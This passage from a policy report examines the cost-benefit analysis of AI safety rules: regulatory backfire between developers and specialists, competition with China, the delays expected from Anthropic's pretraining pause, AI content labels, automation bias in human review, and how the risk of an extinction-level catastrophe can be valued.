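With minimum levels of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without a rule. They would not reach this result on their own, because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it. If the developer voluntarily added 0.50, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.13. A binding rule on both firms lets each rely on the other to meet its minimum.

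The table also shows that a strict rule on the specialist alone can achieve the same level of safety. In that case, the developer does just enough to keep the specialist from walking away, and the specialist makes no profit. Any unexpected cost would then drive it out of the market. Putting a duty on the developer as well spreads the burden, but the duty has to be substantial. If the specialist's minimum is 0.40, requiring the developer to add 0.10 still leaves final safety at 0.40.

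### How likely is the backfire?

If the firms split revenue equally, only minimum levels between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety. Below 0.375 the developer keeps working, and above 0.50 safety can't end up lower than it started. Safety can therefore fall by at most a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire. They also simulated nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which firms choose performance as well as safety, and again found that rules backfired when the minimum was just below what firms would have done anyway.

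The range is narrower if the firms can renegotiate after hearing about the rule. If they choose the split that gives them the largest combined profit, the model's formulas imply that safety falls only for minimum levels between about 0.44 and 0.50. This is because with a weaker rule, the firms can agree on a split that keeps the developer working.

The result also assumes the developer has no other reason to make its model safe. A company that sells a chatbot directly to the public, or fears a lawsuit, would have a reason not to cut its safety work even if every specialist had to make up the difference. The model is therefore a warning about laws that put a light duty on the firms that adapt AI and none on the firms that build it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, puts duties on both.

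*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a second model, in which one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies pay for such accidents, so they want safer models. Both they and the provider can pay for extra safety training.

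Suppose each agency finds it worthwhile to have 100 units of safety training in total (the figures are invented). The agency adds 70 units if the provider supplies the equivalent of 30, and 100 if the provider supplies nothing. A rule requiring 80 units changes nothing. A rule requiring 120 raises the total to 120, and the provider does at least as much as before. In this model, a minimum safety level never reduces the total.

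The two models differ mainly in when the firms settle on a price. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms divide the revenue before the developer starts work. Once the specialist has to reach the minimum anyway, extra effort earns the developer no extra money. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. Each unit of safety training it supplies saves the agencies money, and it can charge them for part of the saving. Developers usually release a model before most of their customers sign up, so Tsoy's order seems closer to the ordinary market. Laufer and colleagues' order may fit a developer and a specialist that agree to a partnership in advance.

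Tsoy found a different danger in strict rules, which reduce profits. If a rule is strict enough, the provider may leave the market or the firms may refuse to use AI. If the travel agencies go back to human staff, they lose the benefits of AI but have no AI accidents. But some of them might switch to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Tsoy calculated that firms using such a model would generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider would be paying for any of it. A demanding test that applied only to the provider could therefore make the agencies' chatbots less safe by driving the provider away.

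Tsoy's model also covers legal liability. If a regulator only divides existing liability between the provider and the firms, safety work stays the same, because the provider raises its fee to cover its share. New liability usually increases safety work, but it can have the opposite effect if training can't prevent most accidents, because the liability then makes the whole business less profitable and leaves less to invest.

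Neither model uses data from real companies. Tsoy's assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

### Does safety work push AI development abroad?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it helps countries with weaker rules, especially China. A rule reduces safety in this way only if it shifts development or users to foreign developers whose models are more dangerous than the ones they replace.

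Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule halves the harm done per user. Some users leave for foreign models that are twice as harmful as the domestic ones were before the rule. If *m* is the share of users who leave, total harm returns to its old level of 1 when:

0.5 × (1 − *m*) + 2 × *m* = 1, so *m* = 1/3

A third of users would have to leave before the rule did more harm than good. If the foreign models were only as harmful as the old domestic ones, losing every user would only cancel the benefit. How easily people can leave depends on whom the rule covers. The AI Act covers any developer that sells in the EU, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its office to another country. A rule that applied only to companies training models within a country would be easier to avoid.

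A rule might also slow domestic developers enough for foreign ones to overtake them. The best-known estimate of that risk is in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. He considered laws that make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass deaths. Two non-profit organisations that do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He assumed that a large company would pay $25 million and compared this with the low end of his range for the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-6:

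$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1 percent

People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure of 1 percent, ten times higher. He allowed another 1 percent for later rules such as outside audits. At the time he put America's lead in computing power at ten to one, so a 2 percent rise in training costs would shrink it to about 9.8 to one.

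Alexander equated a tenfold lead in computing power with one to two years of progress. If each doubling of the lead is worth the same amount of time, a 2 percent loss sets America back three to six days. He compared this with a projection that letting American firms sell advanced chips to China could cut America's yearly advantage in new computing power from about thirty to one to less than two to one, so by his reckoning export policy matters far more than safety testing.

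The writer Rohit Krishnan accepted many of these points but not the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does. His example was Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent. He thought it slowed the business by far more than 2.5 percent, although it presumably also prevents enough trouble to be worth having.

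In a comment on the Strange Loop Canon post, Alexander answered that his tenfold increase already covered this friction, so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan replied that friction limits how fast a company can move and doesn't behave like a tax. The difference matters because a developer pays a cost once for each model, while delays from a slower pace accumulate. If compliance made all of a developer's work take 5 percent longer, the developer would fall about 18 days further behind each year, or three months over five years.

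Nobody has measured which description is right. The 1 percent figure comes from informal conversations, and the Facebook example compares a staff count with an impression. But current practice favours Alexander's view. One reader pointed out that leading developers already do most of what these laws require, so the laws add only the friction of doing it under legal supervision. Krishnan's argument is stronger for rules on firms that use AI. Alexander himself thought Colorado's 2024 law, which made organisations check AI-assisted decisions for discrimination, could discourage many small users, and that China hoped to win by using AI more widely.

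Even if rules do shrink America's lead, the lead may not last long enough to matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander noted that no country gained lasting dominance by having electricity early, and every developed country now has it. He limited this point to AI as an ordinary transformative technology. Some people expect AI to start improving itself, which would let the leader pull far ahead. A commenter on Krishnan's post replied that a rival a few months behind would reach the same point a few months later and might then improve faster. The commenter made an exception for a leader that uses its advantage to shut others out, for instance by buying up the supply of chips. The few days Alexander's estimate implies would matter only if the leader did this and the race were very close.

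A safety rule could also help preserve the lead over foreign rivals. Alexander pointed out that safety laws encourage developers to guard their models against theft, which makes the models harder for those rivals to copy. Krishnan doubted that this would change much, because developers already protect models worth billions and Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them. Displacement is possible, but these arguments give an analyst no reason to assume that it would cancel the benefit of a testing rule.

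### How long does a delay last?

Some rules are meant to delay dangerous AI so that researchers and governments have more time to prepare. Such a rule fails if developers use the delay to make progress in other ways. A voluntary pause by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a recent example.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in an essay that also called for new AI laws. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably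 behaves as its makers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

For the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and wants it slowed down, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. A six-week pause in training need not postpone dangerous capabilities by six weeks. If it postponed them by only three days, for example, just 7 percent of the delay would be left:

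3 days ÷ 42 days = 7 percent

A company can make up much of a delay in training a new model because training is only one part of AI research. While it waits, it can run smaller experiments, improve its methods and use its existing models to write code. The new model benefits from that work when training resumes. Rival companies also continue their own work during the delay.

Forecasters have estimated how long some other kinds of delay would last.

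| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay to what |
|---|---|---|
| Companies wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 37 days | Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people |
| Companies wait 60 days before using each new model for AI research | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| Companies may use at most 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable, from January 2027 | About a year | The point at which AI research by AI speeds up sharply |

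The two estimates for waiting periods come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), which uses the AI Futures Project's latest model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry. The total delay is more than twice as long as one wait because the wait applies to every new model. It is still only four months because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose the cap on computing power in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The cap would cause a longer delay because it restricts research all year round and leaves companies no second-best model to use instead.

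These figures come from forecasts about a kind of progress that has never happened. They all come from one source, the AI Futures Project, and don't all concern the same event. They are therefore better evidence on why one type of delay outlasts another than on the number of days. The delay from a single pause probably lasts the least, because developers can work around a pause more easily than a limit that is always in force.

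A pause can still be useful if it delays dangerous capabilities only briefly. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and if its staff used the six weeks well, the next model will be safer and harder to steal whenever it arrives. An analyst should ask what a rule is for, because a rule modelled on the pause could be largely offset if it is meant to postpone a danger, but might work as intended if it is meant to make room for safety work.

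The same reasoning applies to the costs. If a pause sets back AI progress by only three days, it postpones most future benefits by about three days, although the company's customers wait longer for its next model. An assessment that used six weeks for the lost benefits and three days for the protection would be biased against the rule, and the reverse would bias it in the rule's favour.

A pause by one company also leaves its competitors free to catch up. Anthropic had earlier suggested a worldwide arrangement for slowing AI, and said that all the leading developers would have to join and be able to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A law could cover every developer in one country, but Lifland argued that this would not be enough either, because reducing the risk to a very low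 level would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore favours an international agreement. Amodei thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that companies can build powerful AI safely.

### Do labels make unlabelled content more believable?

Several governments require labels on some material made with AI. The AI Act, for example, requires people who publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to disclose that the material is artificial. People may get used to seeing labels and conclude that anything without one is real.

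Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) tested a similar idea in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using warnings from fact-checkers. In their second experiment, 1,568 Americans saw true and false news headlines and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, another saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and a third saw both those warnings and a mark of approval on some of the true headlines.

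| Group | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 29.8 percent shared |
| Warnings only | 16.1 percent shared | 36.2 percent shared |
| Warnings and marks of approval | 13.7 percent shared | 26.9 percent shared |

The warnings worked on the headlines that carried them. But false headlines without a warning became more attractive, presumably because some people assumed that a fact-checker had looked at them and found nothing wrong. This is an offsetting effect, and its size gives the share of false headlines, *s*, that fact-checkers would need to catch for warnings to help overall:

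16.1 × *s* + 36.2 × (1 − *s*) = 29.8, so *s* = 0.32

Labeling false headlines reduces how often people share them overall if fact-checkers label more than about a third of them, and increases it if they label fewer. This threshold is a rough estimate. The real one is probably lower, because people who rarely see a warning would read less into its absence.

A labelling law for AI might not reach the most dangerous material, because honest publishers will obey it and a fraudster using a cloned voice won't. Labels would then appear mostly on harmless material, and people would be more likely to take unlabelled fakes for real. The third group's results suggest a remedy. Once some true headlines carried a mark of approval, people could no longer read a missing warning as a sign of truth, and they shared slightly fewer unlabelled false headlines than the group that saw no labels. The equivalent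 for AI would be a reliable mark on authentic photographs and recordings.

The experiment is good evidence about warnings that something is false, but "made with AI" doesn't mean false. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested that label in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, with almost 5,000 people in America and Britain. The label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. A weaker label may also cause less misplaced trust in unlabelled material. But it also does harm by making people more doubtful of true information produced with AI's help.

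### Does human review make people rely too much on AI?

Many AI rules require a person to check a machine's decision. The AI Act does so for high-risk systems, and also requires developers to make reviewers aware of automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated advice too readily.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this bias among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 breast scans for signs of cancer, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

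| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 percent | 25 percent |
| Very experienced | 82 percent | 46 percent |

Even the most experienced radiologists overlooked more than half of the wrong suggestions or replaced them with another wrong rating. But automation bias by itself does not make a review rule harmful, because even a reviewer who catches only one mistake in five catches some that would go uncorrected if the machine decided alone.

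Reviewers do harm when they also reject correct decisions. Suppose an AI system is right 90 percent of the time, and a very experienced radiologist has the final say and performs as in the experiment:

0.90 × 82 percent + 0.10 × 46 percent = 78 percent

The review would cut accuracy from 90 to 78 percent. With these figures, it improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 72 percent of the time. The problem would be smaller in practice if radiologists take more care with real patients than they did in the experiment. Choosing a neighbouring category on a rating scale is also usually less serious than missing a cancer.

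A much larger body of evidence points the same way. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. A rule requiring human review, written when reviewers are more accurate than the AI, could therefore reduce accuracy a few years later, after the AI has improved. Review also has purposes other than accuracy, since a person can explain a decision, notice an unusual case or take responsibility.

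Requiring human review could also lead organisations to buy worse AI. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that would not let a faulty program decide who gets a benefit might use it if an official signs off each decision. If the official approves nearly everything, the rule has put into use a bad system that the agency would otherwise have rejected. This remains a conjecture, because the experiments show that reviewers miss errors but not that review requirements lead agencies to buy worse software.

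California's rules on automated decisions could create a related incentive. They apply only where technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement, so a firm could avoid the duties by adding a reviewer. To prevent token checks, the rules count a reviewer only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it and has the authority to change the decision. A regulator could test whether this works by inserting known errors into reviewers' cases and counting how many they correct.

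## How should a small chance of catastrophe be weighed against everyday costs?

Car crashes and poisonings happen often enough for researchers to count them, but some AI rules aim to prevent a disaster that has never happened, in which an AI system, or people using one, kills a large part of humanity. So many people would die that even a small chance of this could outweigh all the ordinary costs of a rule. Whether it does depends on how likely the disaster is and how much the rule would reduce that likelihood, and economists have had to guess at both.

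### What removing a 1 percent risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, priced the danger with the kind of VSL that American agencies already use. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposed that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing each American within the next decade or two. At $10 million per statistical life, removing that risk is worth:

1 percent × $10 million = $100,000 per person

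The United States produces about $85,000 per person a year, so the answer is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP). It can be that large because $10 million is the value of all the years a person has left, while GDP measures only one year's output.

The yearly burden depends on how soon the danger arrives. If it arrives in ten years, people could spread the $100,000 over that time and pay $10,000 a year, or 12 percent of GDP. If it arrives in twenty, they could pay 6 percent. Those amounts are the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. How much to spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

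Jones compared his answer with the response to Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3 percent of Americans, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid it. He conceded that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

### How well the money has to work

To turn the $100,000 into a budget, Jones assumed that spending could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. He gave no weight to future generations. In his model, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

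| Change to Jones's assumptions | Recommended spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to the present population | 29.5 |

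Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The average recommended spending was 8.1 percent of GDP a year. Spending at least 1 percent was justified in 65 percent of the simulations, and no spending was justified in 33 percent, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly worked.

These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP costs the average American about $134,000 over ten years. It lowers their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 if a statistical life is valued at $10 million. The gap arises because the formula in the March 2025 version of the paper counts ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. With all ten years of cost included, the best level of spending under Jones's main assumptions is zero, because even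 the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

The claim that spending 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile can be checked without the formula. Over ten years the spending costs $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. On Jones's assumption about effectiveness, it would lower a 1 percent risk by only 0.034 points. It would then be worthwhile only if the starting risk were about 2.5 percent or more, and the claim would hold in a minority of his simulations.

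Jones's first step still holds after this correction, and his assumption about effectiveness may be far too pessimistic. He had no data on what safety spending achieves, and the first few billion dollars probably do much more good than the average dollar would if a whole year's GDP were spent on safety. But his conclusion has reached politicians in its original form. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, gives the recommendation as more than 8 percent of GDP.

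### A $400 billion package against catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of disaster over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 percent for the century, or 1.85 percent a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, or five in nine, so on these estimates each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

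Shulman and Thornley then listed measures that they expected to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by 0.055 points:

0.055 percent × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

They chose most of these figures to make the test hard to pass. The $7 million is the lowest VSL in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, 7 percent is the highest official discount rate, and the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. With the department's main VSL, a 3 percent discount rate and a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

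The cut of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley asked readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The package breaks even on their cautious figures if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. On Jones's assumption, spending $400 billion, about 1.4 percent of a year's American GDP, would lower a 1 percent AI risk by only about 0.005 points. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect the same money to reduce risk about twenty times as much, although their package covers three dangers and Jones's estimate covers one.

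Of the $320 billion itemised in the package, at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest to protection against pandemics. The historical record could separately support the pandemic measures, since a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No comparable record exists for AI. Still, $10 billion is small enough that, by the method used to justify the package, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one in 65,000.

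They left out future generations because a government that treated the loss of all future people as an overwhelming evil could justify almost any sacrifice, such as cutting pensions to build underground refuges. Voters would reject such policies, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis limits spending to what living people would pay.

### Can the VSL price a risk this large?

A 1 percent risk is about 100 times as large as the one-in-10,000 risks from which economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL), and about ten times as large even when spread over ten years. What people can afford limits how much they would pay to avoid a risk that large, and Jones's figure of $100,000 a person comes to $400,000 for a family of four. Jones allowed for this by assuming that each further dollar people give up hurts them more than the last.

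This objection applies strongly to estimates of the value of removing the whole risk, but only weakly to estimates of the value of a single rule. No rule would cut the risk from 1 percent to zero. A rule that cut it from 1 percent to 0.99 percent would reduce it by one in 10,000, which is the size of change the value of a statistical life (VSL) describes.

For rules that would change the probability of catastrophe far less, the concern is instead that the usual value of a life may be too high. The judge Richard Posner conjectured that people might demand no payment for bearing a minute risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on lawsuits that tried to stop a particle collider, rejects this, arguing that the value of a life does not depend on the probability of losing it. Its simplest calculation multiplies $5 million per life by 6 billion people to get $30 quadrillion, or about 250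 years of the world's current output. Nobody could pay that sum, and it is useful only when multiplied by a small change in probability. Reducing the probability by one in a billion would be worth $30 million.

Health systems value a year of healthy life at far less than the $611,000 implied by HHS's VSL. American researchers often cite $50,000, and Britain's health service has long used £20,000 to £30,000. Shulman and Thornley answered that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and has no principled basis, and that updating it for inflation and growth would put it above $100,000. At $100,000, their package is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, it would be worth half that and would fail a cost-benefit test, although they believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

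Part of the gap is reasonable, because a health service with a fixed budget has to ask what else the money would buy, while the VSL measures what people would give up from their own incomes. The lower price would be right if a government took the $400 billion from its hospitals. The VSL is more suitable for a safety rule, because the rule's burden falls on people through higher prices and delayed products. But a measure that passes a test based on the VSL is not necessarily the best use of money, since some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000.

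### How likely is the disaster?

The benefit of a safety measure is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. A person who puts the risk at 10 percent will therefore value the same measure a hundred times as highly as a person who puts it at 0.1 percent, and serious people differ by that much. Leigh cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published in leading outlets. It asked in three different ways about the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those figures include outcomes in which people survive. Shulman and Thornley noted that researchers' answers to an earlier survey had changed implausibly with minor changes in wording.

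At a 5 percent risk, spending 1 percent of GDP a year passes the cost-benefit test even with Jones's assumption about effectiveness. At a 0.1 percent risk, the spending would have to be about 25 times as effective as he assumed to pass.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argued that even a low p(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, justifies a great deal of spending. Using figures that match the view of Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic of AI doom, they found that society should still be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the risk. But their comparison assumes the spending makes a good outcome certain. No known programme offers that certainty, and one that only reduced the risk would be worth less.

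### Money for research and rules for companies

Jones's calculation and Shulman and Thornley's both concern spending. Safety research costs a government little besides the money, but a rule that makes developers wait also keeps useful products from the public, and neither calculation includes that loss. A rule can also leave the risk unchanged if it covers the wrong companies, so an official who wants to apply these calculations to a particular rule has to show how much that rule lowers the chance of disaster.

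Leigh's lecture contains a better argument for government action in general. A company that builds a more capable model keeps much of the profit, while the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to everyone, including competitors and people in other countries. Companies will therefore do too little safety work on their own. This supports some intervention, such as public research money, a tax or a rule, but doesn't establish which would work best. Jones ended by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

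### People who die while helpful AI is delayed

Safety rules can also cost lives by delaying AI that would have saved them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, made this argument in its most extreme form. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped to spread the worry about superintelligence, compared building it with risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumed that superintelligence could defeat ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years instead of the 40 that people have left on average. He counted only people already alive. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching it when:

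(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97 percent

The limit falls to 33 percent if successful AI adds only 20 years of life. Both limits are calculated as if a life 35 times as long were 35 times as valuable. Bostrom acknowledged that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and he tested versions in which each extra year is worth less than the one before.

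Safety rules usually delay AI and do not ban it forever, so his results on timing are more relevant. In the simplest version, one person in 40 dies of other causes each year, and safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster falls faster than people die. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Best delay if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year | Best delay if research cuts it by 50 percent a year |
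|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None |
| 5 percent | None | 7 months |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom's model probably makes short delays look too deadly, because it assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. At that rate, 22 percent would die within a decade, but Shulman and Thornley project that about 6 percent of Americans will. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are far from old age. Using that rate in his formula raises the best delay for a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress from 8 months to about 11 years. The best delay would actually be somewhat shorter, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. For a 5 percent risk and the same progress, launching at once is still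 best.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once a system exists and researchers can examine it. In his more detailed models, the best course is therefore to move quickly until then and pause for a few months or years before releasing the system widely. Basing the release on test results works better in these models than a fixed pause. In one scenario it shortened the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and left the risk at release almost unchanged. In another it doubled the wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowered the risk from 15.1 percent to 11.5. A rule that tied release to test results would fit these findings better than one that set a date.

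He also listed ways a pause could do harm. Work could move to less careful countries or into military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Better chips could accumulate during the pause, making progress more sudden once it ended. He wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

In *full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and found that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His description fits the low-risk rows of the table better than the others. Another critic, in the paper's online discussion, objected that the whole argument depends on counting only living people. The reply was that governments typically count even fewer people, since they give little weight to foreigners. That is a fair description of American practice, and Shulman and Thornley's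 calculation has the same limit.

The equal standards that OMB sets for good and bad side effects should apply to both kinds of speculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule delays a medical AI system by one month, and that the system has a 5 percent chance of cutting American deaths by a tenth. About 250,000 Americans die each month:

250,000 × 10 percent × 5 percent = 1,250 expected deaths from the delay

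If the rule also lowers the chance that AI kills all 340 million Americans by one in 100,000, it saves an expected 3,400 lives. If it lowers that chance by one in a million, it saves an expected 340 lives and causes more deaths than it prevents.

### When nobody can put a number on the odds

All these calculations multiply a loss by its probability to get an expected value. In *'We simply do not know'*, Sunstein (2024) examined cases of what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, in which officials can describe the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. He noted that some people see extinction by AI in this way.

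One response is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, an approach known as maximin. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for this approach. On that view, a government may adopt a rule that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe before it can measure the rule's costs and benefits.

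Suppose a rule costs $200 billion and is certain to prevent a disaster that would kill every American, a loss of $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million per life.

| | Loss if AI is safe | Loss if AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | $3.4 quadrillion |
| Rule | $200 billion | $200 billion |

Maximin favours the rule however unlikely the danger is. Expected value favours it when the chance of disaster exceeds one in 17,000:

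$200 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = 0.006 percent

The two methods therefore agree for anyone who thinks the risk is at least 0.01 percent and that the rule would work. They differ over remote dangers, where maximin would require a government to spend almost anything to prevent any disaster someone can describe. Its defenders avoid this by requiring that the risk be "nontrivial", but judging whether a risk is trivial requires a rough estimate of its probability.

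Maximin also gives no guidance when both choices could end in catastrophe. For example, AI might help stop an engineered pandemic, and a rule that delayed AI would then leave people exposed for longer. To choose between the two dangers, an official has to ask which is more likely. The 2023 edition of Circular A-4, since revoked, told agencies to apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks too.

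Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. The principle's best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, forbids governments to use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This version is compatible with cost-benefit analysis because officials still have to judge whether a measure is cost-effective. A stronger version would keep a product off the market until its maker proved it was safe. Druzin and colleagues favour this for AI because they think developers should understand the threat before they sell anything. They concede that shifting the burden of proof lacks broad international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to shift it in a 2010 case about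 pulp mills. The stronger version also does not account for people, such as patients, who would have used the product in the meantime.

Bronwyn Howell's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that no rule can prevent harm that nobody can foresee. Howell argued that some harm is inevitable while society learns, so rules should deal with particular uses of AI. Leigh drew the opposite conclusion, that uncertainty is a reason to do more about extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Howell's approach suits a biased lending program, whose victims can complain and whose maker can correct it. Leigh's is more suitable for the few systems that could cause an irreversible disaster, though it depends on being able to tell which systems those are.

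## Which indirect effects belong in the analysis, and what if they cannot be measured?

Every effect of a rule has further effects. If outside testing delays a new AI model by a month, a company that builds medical software on it also releases late, some hospitals keep their older software for longer, and a few patients get a worse diagnosis. Those patients miss more work, and their employers earn less. An analyst has to stop tracing these effects somewhere, and that choice can determine whether the rule passes a cost-benefit test.

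### Which effects to study

Under the 2003 Circular, agencies should first study the side effects that could change how the main options rank, and may leave out minor or highly speculative ones. Rough figures are enough to apply this test. Suppose that, counting only the effects priced so far, testing every AI model has a net benefit of $500 million a year and testing only the most capable models has one of $800 million. An effect worth at most $20 million cannot close the $300 million gap, so the analyst can list it without estimating it precisely. But if testing the smaller models might also prevent $400 million of fraud a year, the order could reverse, and the analyst should estimate that benefit properly even if doing so is hard. An effect that is the same under both rules cannot change which is better, though a large one could make both worse than having no rule.

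To judge whether an effect is too speculative to include, the analyst should multiply its size by its probability. A one-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $100 billion counts as $100 million a year, which is more than many certain but small effects. An effect should be called "highly speculative" only when nobody can explain how the rule would cause it or set even a rough upper limit on its size, not merely because it is uncertain. For example, estimates of how much useful AI a testing rule would delay are very uncertain, but it is easy to see how the rule would cause the delay.

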